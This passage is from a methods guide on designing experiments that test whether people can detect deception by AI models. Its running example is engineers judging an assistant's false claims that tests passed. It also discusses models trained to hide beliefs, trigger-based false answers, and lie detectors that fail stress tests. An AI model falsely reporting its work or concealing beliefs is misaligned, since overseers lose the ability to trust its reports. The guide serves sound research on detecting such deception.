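Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one supports their prediction. One warning sign is a write-up that focuses on the judges' confidence when the prediction was about their verdicts.

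### 2. Give the same judges matched human and AI statements

The published average accuracy of 54% comes mostly from students judging short recordings of strangers. If engineers score 65% on AI reports, the difference could come from the engineers, the written format or the subject. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, the company should also give the same engineers reports by human programmers on similar tasks, mixed in random order with the AI reports.

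Using the same judges for human and AI statements matters more when measuring truth bias or confidence than when measuring accuracy. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, analysed more than 45,000 judgments of human statements. Differences between judges explained 12% of the variation in lie-or-truth verdicts and 46% of the variation in confidence, but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. If one group judges humans and another judges AI, a difference in how trusting the groups are could therefore easily look like a difference in truth bias towards the two.

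Shortening AI reports to match the length of human reports may remove what makes the AI reports convincing, so it is worth testing unedited ones as well.

The human reports are a check on the whole experiment. If engineers detect 80% of their colleagues' false reports, the task probably differs from the standard experiment in ways unrelated to AI. Researchers should also check whether verdicts on human reports depend on how many AI reports the judge has already seen, because suspicion can carry over.

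### 3. Fix the truth label before anyone judges

Researchers should decide which statements are deceptive, and record their evidence, before any judge sees them. If outputs count as deceptive only when they fool someone, deception will inevitably look hard to detect. Choosing material by its difficulty creates a similar problem. Xu and colleagues favoured deception tests on which they expected people alone and AI alone to score below about 85%. That suits a study of whether people and AI can help each other, but the scores are a poor guide to how detectable AI deception is in general.

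The label in the company's test is simple, because a report is false if the testing program's own log shows a failure. A prediction about lies needs evidence of what the model believes, which is much harder to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic AI deception that they can label with confidence. They describe three obstacles:

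- The false statement may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to a trigger, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard assuring the president that secret documents were safe. It described the guard's posture and expression between lines of dialogue, as if writing fiction.
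- The prompt may change what the model treats as true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to make it drop that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation slightly to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

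Researchers can also look for actions that contradict what the model says. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat its user as female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated the user's sentences into French, it used feminine forms, which is evidence of the belief it denied. However, they point out that this approach is circular, because proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can only label lies that leave evidence, and the results may not apply to better-hidden lies.

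Instructing a model to lie gives clearer labels, but the lies may differ from uninstructed ones. When Asad and colleagues told three models to give false answers, the models rated the chance that their deceptive answers were correct at only 0.05 to 0.12 on average. But one of the models gave comparatively high ratings to its deceptive answers on DeceptionBench, where nobody had told it to lie.

Even widely used labels contain errors. DeceptionBench's labels reportedly matched human judgment 97.1% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide what was true. Two experts independently labelled 600 DeceptionBench scenarios for *DECOR* (2026), a project on auditing AI deception. They agreed on 97% of responses about the economy but only 78% of those about education.

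Random label errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If 10% of labels are wrong, a judge who is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Statements on which almost every judge disagrees with the label are worth rechecking, although some may simply be convincing lies. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should recheck these statements together with a random sample of others, because rechecking only the ones that judges got "wrong" would favour the judges.

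### 4. Build honest controls by the same process

Honest and deceptive outputs should differ only in whether they mislead. The company could give the assistant many tasks with identical instructions and keep the reports that claim every test passed. It could then check the logs to see which claims are true, and choose equal numbers of true and false reports on similar tasks.

Research on automatic lie detectors shows the risk of relying on a finding without testing it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that look for falsehoods in a model's internal activity. The true answers came from models acting as a helpful assistant, and the false ones came from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising the instructions.

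The researchers then placed the true and false answers under the same character's instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33. A detector by Cundy and Gleave stayed at about 0.90. Its training data paired true and false answers to the same instructions, so it could not have learned to rely on differences between instructions.

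The detectors also failed to distinguish true answers from answers that followed instructions. In another test, a model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the existing detectors scored below chance, so they usually rated the false but correctly formatted answer as more truthful.

People may also rely on incidental patterns, such as length, and a small set of statements with the pattern reversed can reveal this. If the false reports in the main test tend to be shorter, researchers can add a set in which the true ones are shorter. Judges who score well on the main test but below 50% on the reversed set were probably relying on length.

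If the prediction concerns lies, the controls should also include honest mistakes, because a judge who flags those as often as lies is at best detecting falsehood. Gupta and colleagues found that two lie detectors often flagged harmless material, such as sarcasm or a translation of someone else's deceptive sentence.

### 5. Ask for a yes-or-no verdict where truth bias matters

To measure truth bias, researchers need a verdict on each statement. A seven-point honesty scale doesn't provide this, because a rating of 4 could mean "probably true" to one person and "I can't tell" to another. Researchers disagree about whether scales also affect measured accuracy. *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling* (Levine, Shaw and Shulman, 2010) examined a claim that people detect deception accurately when they can rate honesty on a scale. A simple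 compromise is to ask for the verdict first and a confidence rating afterwards.

Judges who know that half the statements are false may try to balance their answers. Nearly every judge will then call close to 50% of statements truthful, which hides the bias. In an experiment reanalysed by Levine et al. (2021), 50 people judged one another's short answers without being told what proportion were lies. On average they called 63% of the answers truthful, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between judges.

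Asking people whether something is true can make them suspicious. The company could therefore ask each engineer whether to release the code before asking whether the report is truthful. If engineers release code based on reports they later call false, they rely on the assistant more than their verdicts suggest.

### 6. Measure which cues exist and which ones judges use

Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether judges lacked evidence or used it badly. To find out, they should have people or software that don't know the labels record features of each report, such as its length, hedging and number of checkable details. They can then fit the two lens model equations.

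An equation with many cues will seem to work well on the statements used to fit it, even if the cues are worthless. If its accuracy drops sharply on new statements, the original figure was too high as a measure of how much evidence the judges had. There may also be an important cue that nobody recorded. The usual sign is that judges agree closely with one another but the recorded cues barely predict their verdicts.

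A correlation between a cue and judges' verdicts doesn't prove that the judges used the cue. Reports with fewer hedges might also be longer, for example, and judges might be responding to the length. Researchers can test whether hedging matters by showing some judges the original report and others the same report without the hedges. If both groups reach similar verdicts, hedging probably wasn't influencing them.

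### 7. Repeat the test after retraining

A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, or for the same version under a new system prompt. The company should run the new version on fresh tasks of the same kind, because the old ones may be in its training data.

The new test should include some reports from the old version. If engineers now judge those differently, the engineers have changed, perhaps because they learned from experience. If their accuracy has fallen only on the new reports, the model is the more likely cause. Smith and colleagues also warn that an evaluation designed for one model may not work for another, so researchers need to read some of the new outputs before trusting the scores.

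### Why thousands of outputs are still one sender

*Stimulus sampling* means using several examples of the category an experiment is about. An experiment on "AI deception" that uses one model has only one example of an AI sender, even if it uses thousands of that model's outputs.

Levine et al. studied the same problem with human senders. They simulated thousands of experiments by repeatedly drawing judges and senders from the 50-person experiment, then measured how much average accuracy varied across the simulations. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the number of fully independent judgments whose average accuracy would vary by the same amount.

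| Design | Total judgments | Standard deviation of accuracy | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sender, 500 judges | 500 | 6.2 points | about 65 |
| 1 sender, 1,000 judges | 1,000 | 6.0 points | about 70 |
| 1,000 senders, 1 judge | 1,000 | 2.8 points | about 320 |
| 20 senders, 50 judges | 1,000 | 2.1 points | about 560 |

Doubling the number of judges for a single sender did almost nothing to make the results more stable, because every judge was responding to the same person. Levine et al. recommend at least 500 judgments in total, and at least 20 senders with 50 judges to keep results within 10 points of the average.

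Almost all research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals, used one set of materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes this case and explains that when an experiment uses a fixed number of examples, adding participants typically cannot raise its chance of detecting a real effect to 100%.

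*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) points out that using too few examples can also make it unclear what an experiment has measured. For example, if one model tends to answer questions with questions when misleading someone, judges who notice this have learned that model's habit, which other models may not share.

Two experiments in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* support the view that accuracy depends mainly on the sender, but results from Volz and colleagues are a serious objection to it. They used several messages from each sender, analysed the effects of senders and messages separately, and found that messages explained 21% of the variation in accuracy while senders made no difference. In the data that Levine et al. used, each sender gave only eight answers, so some of the instability they found may come from individual answers.

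If Volz and colleagues are right, many varied statements from one person could be almost as informative as statements from many people. Assuming the same of AI models would be risky, because training can change all of a model's outputs at once.

The effect on claims about AI in general is easy to calculate. If accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, and researchers collect N judgments spread evenly over k models, the standard error of the average is roughly:

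√(τ² ÷ k + p(1 − p) ÷ N)

In the 50-person experiment, accuracy varied between senders by about 8 points. If models vary as much, 10,000 judgments of a single model give an estimate accurate to within about 1 point for that model, but the standard error for AI in general is still 8 points. Spreading the same judgments over ten models reduces that error to 2.6 points.

Data from one model can't show how much models differ. With several models, researchers can leave out each one in turn and see whether the result changes. Models from the same developer may share much of their training, so ten versions of one model provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. A company that tests only its own assistant can still reach a useful conclusion if it limits the claim to the version and system prompt it tested.

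### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether engineers are more accurate with AI reports than with human ones, and a difference between 54% and 60% would matter. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of independent judgments needed for each kind of sender is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,065

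The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. A slightly different version of the formula gives 1,068, so about 1,070 is a reasonable target, or 2,140 judgments in all.

This assumes that every judgment is independent, which is false if several people judge the same report. If *m* people judge each report, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in accuracy due to differences between reports. The figures from Volz and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.05 for human statements, excluding the difference between lies and truths, which the experimenter controls.

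| People judging each report | Judgments per kind of sender | Different reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| 5 | about 1,280 | about 260 |
| 20 | about 2,090 | about 100 |
| 50 | about 3,690 | about 75 |

People differ little in how accurately they detect lies but more in truth bias. If the same is true when they judge AI reports, repeated judgments by the same person matter little for accuracy but more for truth bias. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between judges, reports and models. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers seldom allow for differences between their materials. Ignoring those differences makes confidence intervals too narrow, and a "significant" result may disappear when someone repeats the experiment with new reports.

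### What a verdict means when deception is rare

An experiment in which half of the outputs are deceptive can make judges look far more useful than they would be in daily work. Suppose that only 2% of an assistant's outputs are deceptive, and that judges perform as they did in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, catching 47% of lies and wrongly flagging 39% of truths. Out of 10,000 outputs:

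- 200 are deceptive, and judges flag 94 of them.
- 9,800 are truthful, and judges flag 3,822 of them.
- The chance that a flagged output is deceptive is 94 ÷ (94 + 3,822) = 2.4%.

The flag raises the probability of deception only from 2% to 2.4%. In a test with equal numbers of deceptive and truthful outputs, about 55% of the same judges' flags would be correct. If 2% of outputs are deceptive and the judges still catch 47% of them, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 39% to just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct.

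Testing only at the natural rate isn't practical either, since 1,070 judgments would include only about 21 of deceptive outputs, too few to measure how many the judges catch. A better method is to measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately in a balanced test, then apply them to the expected rate of deception. The accuracy of the result depends on that expected rate, so the company should repeat the calculation for several plausible values. A second test with mostly truthful reports can show whether engineers raise fewer false alarms when deception is rare.
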